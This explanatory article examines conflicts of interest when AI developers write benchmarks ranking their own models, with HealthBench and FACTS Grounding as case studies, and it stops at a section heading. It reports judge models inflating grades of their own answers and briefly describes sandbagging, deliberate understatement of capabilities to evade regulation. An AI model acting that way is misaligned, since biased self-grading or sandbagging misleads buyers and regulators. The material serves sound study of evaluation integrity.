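# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write the benchmarks that rank their own models

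## What a benchmark is and where its author makes choices

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The scoring rule turns each model's answers into a number, and a published ranking, called a leaderboard, orders the models by that number. Companies that develop AI models announce these scores with most of their new releases. Increasingly, they also write, pay for or own the benchmarks, so one company may design the test, enter its own model and grade its competitors' models.

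A benchmark's author, meaning the organisation that designs it, has to make choices that affect the ranking. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission Joint Research Centre review of about 100 critical studies, concludes that no benchmark is neutral, because each rests on value judgements as well as technical ones. This is as true of a university's benchmark as of a company's, but an AI developer also earns money when its own model does well.

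### One test from start to finish

Alder, Birch and Cedar are fictional companies that sell competing language models. Alder wants to publish a benchmark of how well models answer tenants' questions about their leases.

Alder first has to define the skill. It can't measure "understanding a lease" directly, so it gives the model a lease and a question, and a grader compares the model's answer with a lawyer's. Researchers call how well a score supports claims about the underlying skill its construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 conference papers to see how benchmark authors deal with construct validity, and drew up a checklist of recommended practice. The author still chooses what to measure. If Alder's model handles long documents well but arithmetic badly, Alder can define the skill as finding the right clause in an eighty-page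 lease and leave out rent calculations.

Alder must then choose the items. It could pay lawyers to write them or use real questions that customers have typed into its product. Customer questions are cheaper and more realistic. But Alder's engineers have spent months improving the model on just that kind of question, and some of the questions may already be in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

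Alder collects 600 questions and keeps 400, dropping those that are unclear or too easy. Some authors also use adversarial filtering, keeping only the questions that certain chosen models get wrong, which lowers those models' scores. Selective review can also bias scores less visibly. Alder's staff review the questions their model fails and delete those with real flaws, but they never review equally flawed questions that the model happened to get right. Suppose that Alder's and Birch's models each answer 280 of the 400 questions correctly. The staff then delete ten flawed questions, all of which Alder's model missed and seven of which Birch's got right. Alder's model now leads with 280 out of 390, or 71.8%, to Birch's 273, or 70.0%, even though Alder can defend every deletion.

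The author also chooses the scoring rule. Out of every hundred remaining items, Alder's model answers about 72 correctly and 28 wrongly. Birch's answers about 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines to answer 20. If only correct answers count, Alder wins by 72 to 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, Birch wins by 60 to 44. A tenant about to act on the advice would probably prefer the second rule, but both are defensible. An author who has seen the results under both can pick the one that puts its own model first.

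A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but lease advice comes in paragraphs. Alder therefore writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, such as five points for the correct notice period and two for telling the tenant to put the request in writing. Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so Alder uses a judge model, an AI model that grades answers. The weights can reward habits that Alder has trained into its own model. If that model is also the judge, its lead may widen through self-preference, a judge model's tendency to grade its own answers more generously than they deserve.

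The harness is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, time limits and settings. In a post on why benchmarking is hard, the research group Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each program worded the prompt differently, and their default settings for randomness ranged from 0 to 1. These differences mattered little on such a simple test. An OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the settings, a range that chance alone can produce with 198 questions. The harness matters far more when a model works through many steps with software tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Alder knows which prompts and tools suit its own model, so a harness it builds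 will probably suit that model best, even if every competitor's model runs in the same one.

The computing resources available during a test can also change how models rank. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out at the command line. Anthropic kept the model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the computing resources, in six steps. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. At first the extra resources only prevented crashes, but beyond about three times the recommended allowance the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software libraries and run out of memory under a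 tight limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed, so whoever sets the limit decides which approach works. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

Alder must also decide which models to enter and at what settings. Many models let the user choose how much computation they spend before answering. Alder can enter its newest model at the highest setting against Birch's at the default, and leave out Cedar, whose new model appeared a week too late. Accidents can also skew the comparison. Epoch AI found that one cloud service did not receive the correct effort setting for an OpenAI model, so the model performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that its model's score on a single benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between two programming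 interfaces. A developer will soon notice such a fault in its own model's results, but has much less reason to look for one in a competitor's.

Finally, when Alder publishes the benchmark, it chooses the headline number and the chart, and decides whether to give outsiders the items and the code. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results. Alder can also withhold the benchmark if Birch's model comes first, and then the public sees only the tests whose results Alder liked.

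### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

Alder has not reported any false numbers. Fraud would require deception, such as inventing scores or secretly training the model on the answers. A conflict of interest exists when someone judging a matter stands to gain from one outcome, whether or not their judgement is biased.

The idea is old in medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter, distinguishes a primary interest, such as sound research, from a secondary one, such as income. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that the secondary interest will have undue influence. For Alder, the primary interest is an accurate comparison and the secondary one is sales. The conflict exists from the day Alder starts work on the benchmark. Pointing it out is a judgement about Alder's situation and does not accuse its staff.

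Good intentions do not remove the risk, since a conflict of interest can influence people without their noticing. Outsiders also cannot easily find out what the intentions were. The National Academies argue that research involves so many small decisions that even a full review of them would probably not give a clear picture of the motives. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, likewise calls widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove. Hand-made tests may favour particular models "inadvertently or strategically", according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), and a buyer who ends up with the wrong model loses the same amount in either case.

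Alder might reply that people should judge the benchmark itself and ignore its author's interests. In medicine, the National Academies answer that many of the people affected cannot assess the work, and those who can may not be able to do so until after the damage is done. Alder's argument is stronger for benchmarks, because outsiders can repeat a published benchmark far more easily than a clinical trial. In a third-party re-run, an organisation that sells none of the models tested runs the benchmark again. Epoch AI ran GPQA itself and found no significant difference between its scores and those developers had reported for their leading models. That is good evidence of honest reporting on that test. But a re-run repeats only the steps from the harness onwards, and keeps the author's definition of the skill, choice of items and usually the scoring rule.

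Bias is a systematic departure of results from the truth, and a conflict of interest alone does not prove it. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) looked for bias in 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. Industry funding as such made no significant difference to the results. Within the 95 industry-funded trials, however, the odds of a result in favour of the test drug (the newer statin, where the trial compared two) were about 20 times as high if its own manufacturer had paid. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 4 to 93), and part of the effect could come from companies running the trials they expect to win. The association is still strong, and it appeared in head-to-head comparisons paid for by one of the competitors, which is Alder's situation.

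A similar check on an AI benchmark, *SemVerBench* (2026), found that no model did significantly better on items from its own family. The benchmark covers the rules that software packages use to state which versions of other packages they accept, and three of its four groups of items came from AI models. Google's Gemini did significantly worse on its own family's items, scoring 70.0% against 83.9% on the others. But each family had only 60 items, and even a ten-point advantage for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant. The check could therefore easily have missed an advantage of two or three points, which is often the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

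### Who relies on rankings

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, the US standards agency NIST lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. It also says that consistent practices for these evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". A commentary in Fortune (2025) warned companies that choosing a model by leaderboard alone can waste their budgets and leave them with errors that benchmark scores rarely capture.

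Developers also use high scores to attract investors, as Eriksson and colleagues note, and the press publicizes the scores. In July 2026 the Associated Press article *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had placed first in a coding ranking by the evaluation platform Arena. It compared the excitement with the market panic after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025. Three months later a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached fourth place on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It lost that place within about a week, when the firm updated the index, which *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) called a major blow to the company. Artificial Analysis is an independent tester, not a developer grading its own models, but the episode suggests how much a benchmark owner's decisions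 can matter to a company.

Regulators have more recently begun to use benchmarks too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, a classification that places extra duties on their developers. This can give a developer a reason to want a lower score. Eriksson and colleagues describe "sandbagging", in which a developer deliberately understates what a model can do, for example to avoid safety regulation.

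### How many developers write their own tests

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted how often developers do what Alder does. They recorded every benchmark highlighted in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they used 231 different ones. In 36 cases, about one in six, a developer had tested its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly written. OpenAI accounted for 10 of these cases.

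Of those 36 benchmarks, 52.8% dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all benchmarks in the dataset. Baack and colleagues see a growing trend and may well be right, but a single year of data cannot establish it. Developers often introduce a new benchmark with a new model, and if they later drop it, self-written benchmarks will look new in any year's count.

Among people who write benchmarks, 43.9% work in industry and 39.0% in academia. The gap was wider for benchmarks published in 2025, at 49.3% against 33.0%. These percentages are based on individual people, so a paper with hundreds of authors affects them far more than a paper with five. An industry affiliation also doesn't necessarily mean working for a company whose models are being ranked.

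Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer. Readers cannot find competitors' scores on these benchmarks in the competitors' own announcements, so they depend on whatever comparisons the developer chose to publish. Someone other than the developer wrote at least 110 of the 146, so developers pick unusual tests much more often than they write their own. Some tests written by developers do become widely used. For example, SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, was the eighth most popular benchmark in the dataset.

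The count covers release announcements but not model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe a model's testing and safety. The dataset also contains no scores, so it doesn't show how often a benchmark author's own model came first. Bohacek discloses that he used to work for Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the 11 developers.

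## HealthBench: OpenAI's medical test, graded by an OpenAI model

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a public benchmark of how well AI models answer health questions. Like Alder, OpenAI defined the skill, collected the items, designed the scoring, supplied the judge model and entered its own models. GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the models being graded.

Each of the 5,000 items is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. According to the technology news site TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the conversations are in 49 languages. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies, handling uncertainty and global health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with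 48,562 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation.

OpenAI also reports scores on two subsets. "Hard" consists of 1,000 difficult conversations. An OpenAI model that scored 53.0% on the full set scored 22.8% on this subset. "Consensus" covers 3,671 conversations but uses only 34 broad criteria.

At the launch, OpenAI compared its models with doctors. In tests from September 2024, doctors working without AI scored lowest, and doctors could still improve the models' answers by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, were outscoring the doctors' answers. GPT-4.1 graded both the doctors' answers and its own.

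### Scoring one conversation

A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes a fault. The judge reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It doesn't see the points. A program then works out the score:

conversation score = (points for good features − penalties for faults) ÷ total points available for good features

In an imaginary conversation, a woman writes that her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, hit his head this morning and now has a headache. She asks whether he can wait until tomorrow to see a doctor. One model gives a long answer and another a short one.

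| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them to go to an emergency department now | +10 | met | met |
| Explains that warfarin makes bleeding in the skull more likely | +7 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs, such as vomiting or drowsiness | +5 | met | not met |
| Asks when he took his last dose | +3 | not met | not met |
| Suggests waiting at home | −8 | not met | not met |
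| Buries the advice in unnecessary detail | −4 | met | not met |

The good features are worth 25 points in total. The long answer earns 22 and loses 4, so it scores 18, or 72%. The short one scores 17, or 68%. An answer that only told the family to wait would score −32%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, and OpenAI's code reports a negative average as zero.

Now suppose the doctor who wrote the rubric cared more about brevity. She gives the warning signs 3 points instead of 5 and raises the penalty for unnecessary detail from 4 to 6. The maximum falls to 23, the long answer drops to 61%, and the short one rises to 74%. Both sets of points are medically reasonable, but a different model ranks first under each.

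The judge can affect the score just as much. With the original points, the long answer scores 88% instead of 72% if the judge misses the unnecessary detail.

### What the rubrics reward

A rubric that gives points for each useful thing in an answer tends to favour long answers. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters on HealthBench. The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, further trained six existing models on medical questions with answers generated by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

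All six models then scored higher on HealthBench. The smallest gain was under one point, but EuroLLM-9B went from 18.7% to 34.0%. Its average on four multiple-choice medical tests barely changed, from 44.6% to 44.4%, while its HealthBench answers became about three times as long. Most of the models improved most in completeness, but communication quality got worse in four of the six.

OpenAI's scoring code includes a length adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied it, four of the six models kept a significant gain and the other two fell below their starting scores. Their version of Google's Gemma 3 model led MedGemma, Google's own medical version, by 56.2% to 54.8% before the adjustment and trailed it by 45.9% to 48.1% afterwards.

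Like Alder, OpenAI could benefit from a rubric that rewards habits it has trained into its own models. Developers use rubrics in training, rewarding a model for each criterion its answer meets. A company that used similar rubrics for training and testing would gain an advantage on its own benchmark, even if it never trained on the test items.

The EPFL experiment partly tests this idea, since models that imitated an OpenAI model did better on OpenAI's benchmark. But when the team retrained one of the six models, Apertus-70B, on answers from a competitor's model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, it scored another 1.2 points higher on HealthBench. The rubrics therefore seem to reward the long, thorough answers that many recent models write, with little sign that they reward anything specific to OpenAI.

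HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later benchmark of clinicians' work, is more closely connected to an OpenAI product because its items are physicians' conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics, according to the abstract reproduced on Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* page. OpenAI has both the data and the commercial motive to improve its models on such conversations.

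However, OpenAI also chose the items partly because its own current models did poorly on them. Like adversarial filtering, this tends to lower its scores. The two influences have opposite effects, and readers can't separate them using the published results.

Public rankings of HealthBench Professional cover few models. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* page listed four, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first at 66.0%. All four scores were self-reported, and the site had verified none of them. In August, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page listed three models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first at 60.5%. LLM Reference uses length-adjusted scores, and on the original HealthBench the adjustment lowered the wordiest models' scores by about ten points. The two lists may not be comparable, so they don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic leads.

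### Checking the judge against doctors

OpenAI tested its judge, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with those of doctors. The Decoder reported that OpenAI found the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. OpenAI also published 29,511 verdicts for testing judges, each labeled by two to five physicians.

The published set covers only the Consensus criteria, which are broad and can apply to many conversations. It leaves out the tens of thousands of specific criteria. Average agreement also can't show whether a judge's mistakes help one company's models more than another's.

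Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues show how much a judge that passes this kind of check can still change the scores. Their judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 for agreement with the physicians on OpenAI's physician-labelled set, slightly better than the physicians' own 0.672. They then had Gemma and one of Alibaba's Qwen models grade the same answers from gpt-oss-120b, a model for which OpenAI had already published scores with GPT-4.1 as judge.

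| Judge of gpt-oss-120b | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's run) | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma gave a score 7 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full set and almost 12 points higher on Hard, but 6 points lower on Consensus. OpenAI had graded a different set of answers from the same model, so differences in the answers could explain part of the gap. The EPFL team thinks the gap comes from the judge, because its run with little reasoning scored higher than OpenAI's run with a lot of reasoning. The comparison between Gemma and Qwen is the cleanest because they graded identical answers, and their scores still differed by 9 points on the full set and 16 on Hard.

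GPT-4.1 was the strictest of the three judges on the full set and on Hard, even though it was grading an OpenAI model. That doesn't rule out favouritism, because a judge can be strict with every model but slightly less strict with its own family. If it is equally strict with every model, all the scores fall and the ranking stays much the same. To detect self-preference, researchers have to compare how a judge grades its own answers with how it grades other models' answers.

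### Measuring self-preference

A model that judges its own answers to be the best may be right. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) dealt with this problem by starting with tasks that a program can check. They tested twelve models from five families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Every model answered the questions and then judged all twelve sets of answers, including its own.

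They first calculated each judge's overestimation rate. Among the criteria that an answer fails, this is the share that the judge wrongly marks in the answer's favour. They then compared the judge's rate for its own answers with its rate for others':

self-preference ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own answers ÷ average overestimation rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. "Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family. To measure family preference, the researchers replaced the numerator with the average rate for other models in the judge's family.

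The largest ratio came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, but GPT-5 marked 128 of them (38%) as passed when judging its own code. It made this mistake 1.9% of the time for unrelated models' code, which gives a ratio of about 20. Much of the difference may be because GPT-5 writes good code, so its remaining errors are hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own code (95% confidence interval 3 to 13).

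The effect was much weaker on IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

Programs can't check most HealthBench criteria, so the researchers used a panel's majority vote as the correct answer. The panel had one large model from each family, with gpt-oss-120b representing OpenAI. By this standard, GPT-5 wrongly favoured its own answers on 998 of 12,054 criteria, or 8.3%, compared with an average of 5.4% for unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54 (1.44 to 1.64). Six of the twelve judges, including GPT-5, had ratios significantly above 1. Four, including both Llama models, had ratios significantly below 1, and two showed no clear effect.

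Pombal and colleagues also calculated how this affects HealthBench scores. They took the difference between each judge's score for a model and the panel's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to remove general leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100. The smallest Gemma model raised its own by almost 11 points and lowered GPT-5's by more than 12. But that Gemma model was the least accurate of the twelve judges, and few people would choose it to grade a benchmark, so GPT-5's result is the better guide to what could happen in practice.

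The extra 4.6 points didn't change GPT-5's rank, because it also came first under the panel, with 71.2%. The next three were gpt-oss-120b at 63.0%, the largest Qwen model at 60.5% and the largest Gemma model at 58.6%. A bonus of the same size would have moved that Gemma model from fourth place to second.

Self-preference also depended on the subject. In a statistical analysis of 400 conversations, judging its own answer roughly doubled a model's odds of overestimating in conversations about emergency referrals and global health, relative to conversations without a theme label. The estimate for communication was 6.5 times, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 38. Negative criteria added an extra effect of about 8%. A judge overestimates on a negative criterion by missing a fault, as with the long answer about warfarin.

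GPT-4.1 was not one of the twelve judges, so the size of any effect on OpenAI's published ranking can only be inferred. At launch, self-preference could have affected GPT-4.1's own score, while only family preference could have affected o3's. The evidence for family preference among OpenAI's models is mixed. GPT-5 overestimated gpt-oss-120b's HealthBench answers 1.37 times as often as those of unrelated models. But after adjustment for general leniency, its overall score for gpt-oss-120b was 1.5 points lower than the panel's, and its score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 2.0 points higher. These results are compatible because the ratio counts only mistakes in a model's favour, while the scores also reflect credit the judge wrongly withheld.

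### Evidence from other judges

GPT-4o is more closely related to GPT-4.1, and Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared it with human graders in *Play Favorites*. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, collected nine models' answers to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each answer, and so did the models.

The researchers then used a regression to predict a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, and whether the judge or another model in its family wrote the answer. In one of their illustrations, people give two answers 0.5 each, but the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40, a bias of 0.25.

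GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The prompts were general questions and summaries, and the judges gave ratings instead of checking separate criteria. The study therefore makes some bias in GPT-4.1 more plausible but doesn't show how many HealthBench points it would add.

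*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested newer models on 620 questions that US physicians had asked during their work. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered the questions, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

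All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.2 places on average. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers one place higher than the other judges did. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding them offers little protection.

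These figures can't be converted directly into HealthBench points. A ranking forces the judge to choose between answers of similar quality, while a HealthBench judge checks one answer against one criterion. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they used rubrics. The Stanford team also had no independent standard of quality, because its physician review was unfinished, so in principle Sol could have been right about its answers and the other seven judges wrong.

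*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why a model would favour its own answers without recognising them. The study tested whether models from four open model families preferred answers from their own family, using 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families supported that family's answers.

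The researchers then measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, word by word. Text from the judge's own model family was about twice as predictable as other text. Once they accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. Judges may therefore give higher scores to text that resembles their own output, although this kind of analysis can't prove the cause.

The study also shows that a simpler method can easily go wrong. Qwen's answers were the best and those from another family, Yi, were the worst. If the researchers had only measured how much more a judge supported its own family than the others, Qwen would have seemed strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi completely fair. When they compared different judges of the same answers, both families had a bias of 7.6 points.

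### What a panel of judges can fix

An obvious remedy is to use models from several companies as judges, as Google does in its factuality benchmark FACTS. Another is to use blind human graders, as OpenAI does in GDPval, a test of professional work, but they cost far more.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of models from five families that decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the panel cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from about 20 to 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where the bias was already small, the panel made no significant difference for any single member.

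A majority vote removes a mistake only if most of the judges avoid it. The researchers examined criteria that every model had failed, so any judge that gave credit was wrong. The judges tended to make this mistake on the same criteria.

The evidence on what makes a good panel is less clear. Pombal and colleagues credit the benefit mainly to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to a mix of families. But their analysis of 2,497 possible panels averages the members' individual self-preference ratios and doesn't measure the panel's own verdicts. In that analysis, panels with more accurate members had higher average self-preference, probably because GPT-5 was both the most accurate judge and the most biased on LiveCodeBench. They also suggest dropping the criteria on which judges disagree most, which is easier to apply and reduced the bias on IFEval.

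Awuni and colleagues compared different panels of judges with one that represented the four families equally, and the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the results. A benchmark author that picks the judges can influence the ranking even if its own model has only one vote.

*CAREBench*, a benchmark of child-safety risks, illustrates both the worry about models judging others from the same developer and the limits of that worry. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Handshake AI, used a panel of three judges, weighting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 70%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 25% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5%. They chose the weights that best matched the judgements of parents and clinicians. Two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, at 2.3% and 7.0%, while GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 58.0%.

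The researchers checked whether the panel had favoured its own members. The failure rates under each judge showed no strong pattern of self-preference, and removing Opus from the panel left the overall picture the same. A more sensitive regression found that the odds of a judge failing an answer were about 30% lower if the answer came from the judge's own model family. The gaps between models on CAREBench were wide enough that this leniency made little difference to the ranking, but it could decide the order of two models only a point or two apart.

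## FACTS: Google's factuality test with three judges and private questions

In December 2024 Google released FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether AI models stick to a supplied document when answering questions about it. Google used judges from three competing developers and kept half of the items private, whereas HealthBench had a single judge, from OpenAI, and only public items. Google's own models still took the first three places on FACTS Grounding.

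Each of the 1,719 items consists of a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one item, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for current window cleaners. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues explain in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) that outside contractors wrote the items and Google's team then checked every one. The longest documents are about 20,000 words, and just over half of the documents are medical or legal.

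Google left out requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, because it wanted to measure faithfulness to the document separately from other skills. That aim is sensible, but leaving these requests out also affects which models do well. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, came last, and harder requests might have suited them better.

### Two stages of grading

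The judges were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which also competed. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), says the test used judges from different companies because a judge might favor answers from its own model family.

In the first stage, the judges decide whether an answer deals with the request. Suppose a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. An answer is ineligible only if all three judges find major problems with it, and ineligible answers count as wrong. Any one judge can therefore keep an answer eligible, including an answer from a model in its own family.

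In the second stage, each judge checks the answer against the document and marks the whole answer inaccurate if any claim is unsupported. A judge's score for a model is the percentage of answers that are eligible and that the judge rated accurate. The final score is the average of the three judges' scores.

The wording of the judges' instructions strongly affects their verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions on about 400 answers that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. GPT-4o wrongly passed between 18% and 98% of the unsupported answers, depending on the version. For each judge, the team kept the version that best matched the human labels, using a measure that weights both kinds of answer equally. Even with these versions, GPT-4o passed 32% of the unsupported answers, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%.

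### What averaging leaves of a bias

Suppose that Alder, the fictional company from the first section, tests its own model and Birch's, using judges from Alder, Birch and Cedar. Both models should score 80%. Alder's judge gives Alder's model 6 points too many, and the other two judges score both models correctly.

| Model | Alder's judge | Birch's judge | Cedar's judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
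| Alder's | 86% | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Birch's | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Averaging the three judges' scores reduces Alder's advantage to a third, or 2 points. A majority vote on each answer would have removed it entirely, provided the other two judges were right every time. If Birch's judge also favours its own model by 6 points, both models average 82% and the biases cancel out. But a fourth company with an equally good model and no judge on the panel would still get 80% and rank below both.

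Jacovi and colleagues found that the FACTS judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers. If that is a bias of about 3 points, averaging the three judges' scores reduces it to about 1 point. This estimate is rough because some of the 3.23% difference may reflect real quality. The finding also covers only judges grading their own answers, so it doesn't measure whether the Gemini judge favored the winner, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was a different model.

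### The launch ranking

Each judge's scores give a better check. The table combines the public and private items and rounds the scores to whole numbers.

| Model | Gemini judge | GPT-4o judge | Claude judge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 88% | 77% | 86% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88% | 79% | 82% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 72% | 81% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 70% | 84% | 79.4% |
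| GPT-4o | 86% | 73% | 78% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81% | 64% | 77% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 62% | 70% | 71.0% |
| o1-mini | 72% | 50% | 64% | 62.0% |
| o1-preview | 69% | 51% | 65% | 61.7% |

Favouritism by Google's judge can't explain Google's first place. All three judges put a Gemini model first. Without the Gemini judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash would still have led, with about 81% each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have narrowly overtaken Gemini 1.5 Pro for third place. The Gemini judge gave every model high scores, but it gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a smaller lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet than GPT-4o did.

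However, a panel can't correct mistakes that its members share, as the research on HealthBench judges showed. Google also wrote the instructions that all three judges followed.

### Private items and their keeper

Google published 860 items at launch and kept 859 private. Other developers can train on the public items, deliberately or by accident, but the private ones should still show how well their models handle unfamiliar requests.

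Keeping questions private offers less protection when the benchmark's author also builds models it ranks. Researchers often look for contamination by checking whether a model does better on public questions than on private ones. Google had both sets before the launch, so if questions had reached the Gemini teams, Gemini's scores could have risen equally on both. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but comparing the two sets could not rule it out.

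The private items also affect the ranking more than is apparent from the final scores. On the public half, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score across the three judges is only one point higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, at 82.9% to 81.9%. On the private half, its lead is more than seven points, at 84.3% to 76.9%. Google divided the items at random, so the two halves should be about equally hard. Much of the change comes from the eligibility stage, which lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 1 point on the public items and 4.5 on the private ones. Chance or a technical fault in the private run could be part of the reason. Outsiders can re-run the public half but cannot investigate the private half, which produced most of Gemini's lead over Claude.

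The leaderboard is on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions. The technology news site VentureBeat calls it Google's "data science unit". Kaggle's role has grown since the launch. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle owns the private items in the expanded version of FACTS, tests the models and publishes the results.

Having a separate team hold the items may make them less likely to reach the people who train Gemini. But Kaggle employees also helped write the test. Jacovi and colleagues list four of them as authors, two of whom were in the five-person group that designed the benchmark and ran the experiments.

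Kaggle has a reason to be fair to Google's competitors, since it wants them to use its platform. Aaron and Risdal mention in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* that Kaggle also hosts MultiLoKo, a benchmark from Meta. A scandal over FACTS could drive such partners away. Even so, Kaggle's owner, Google, sells one of the models that Kaggle tests.

### From one test to four

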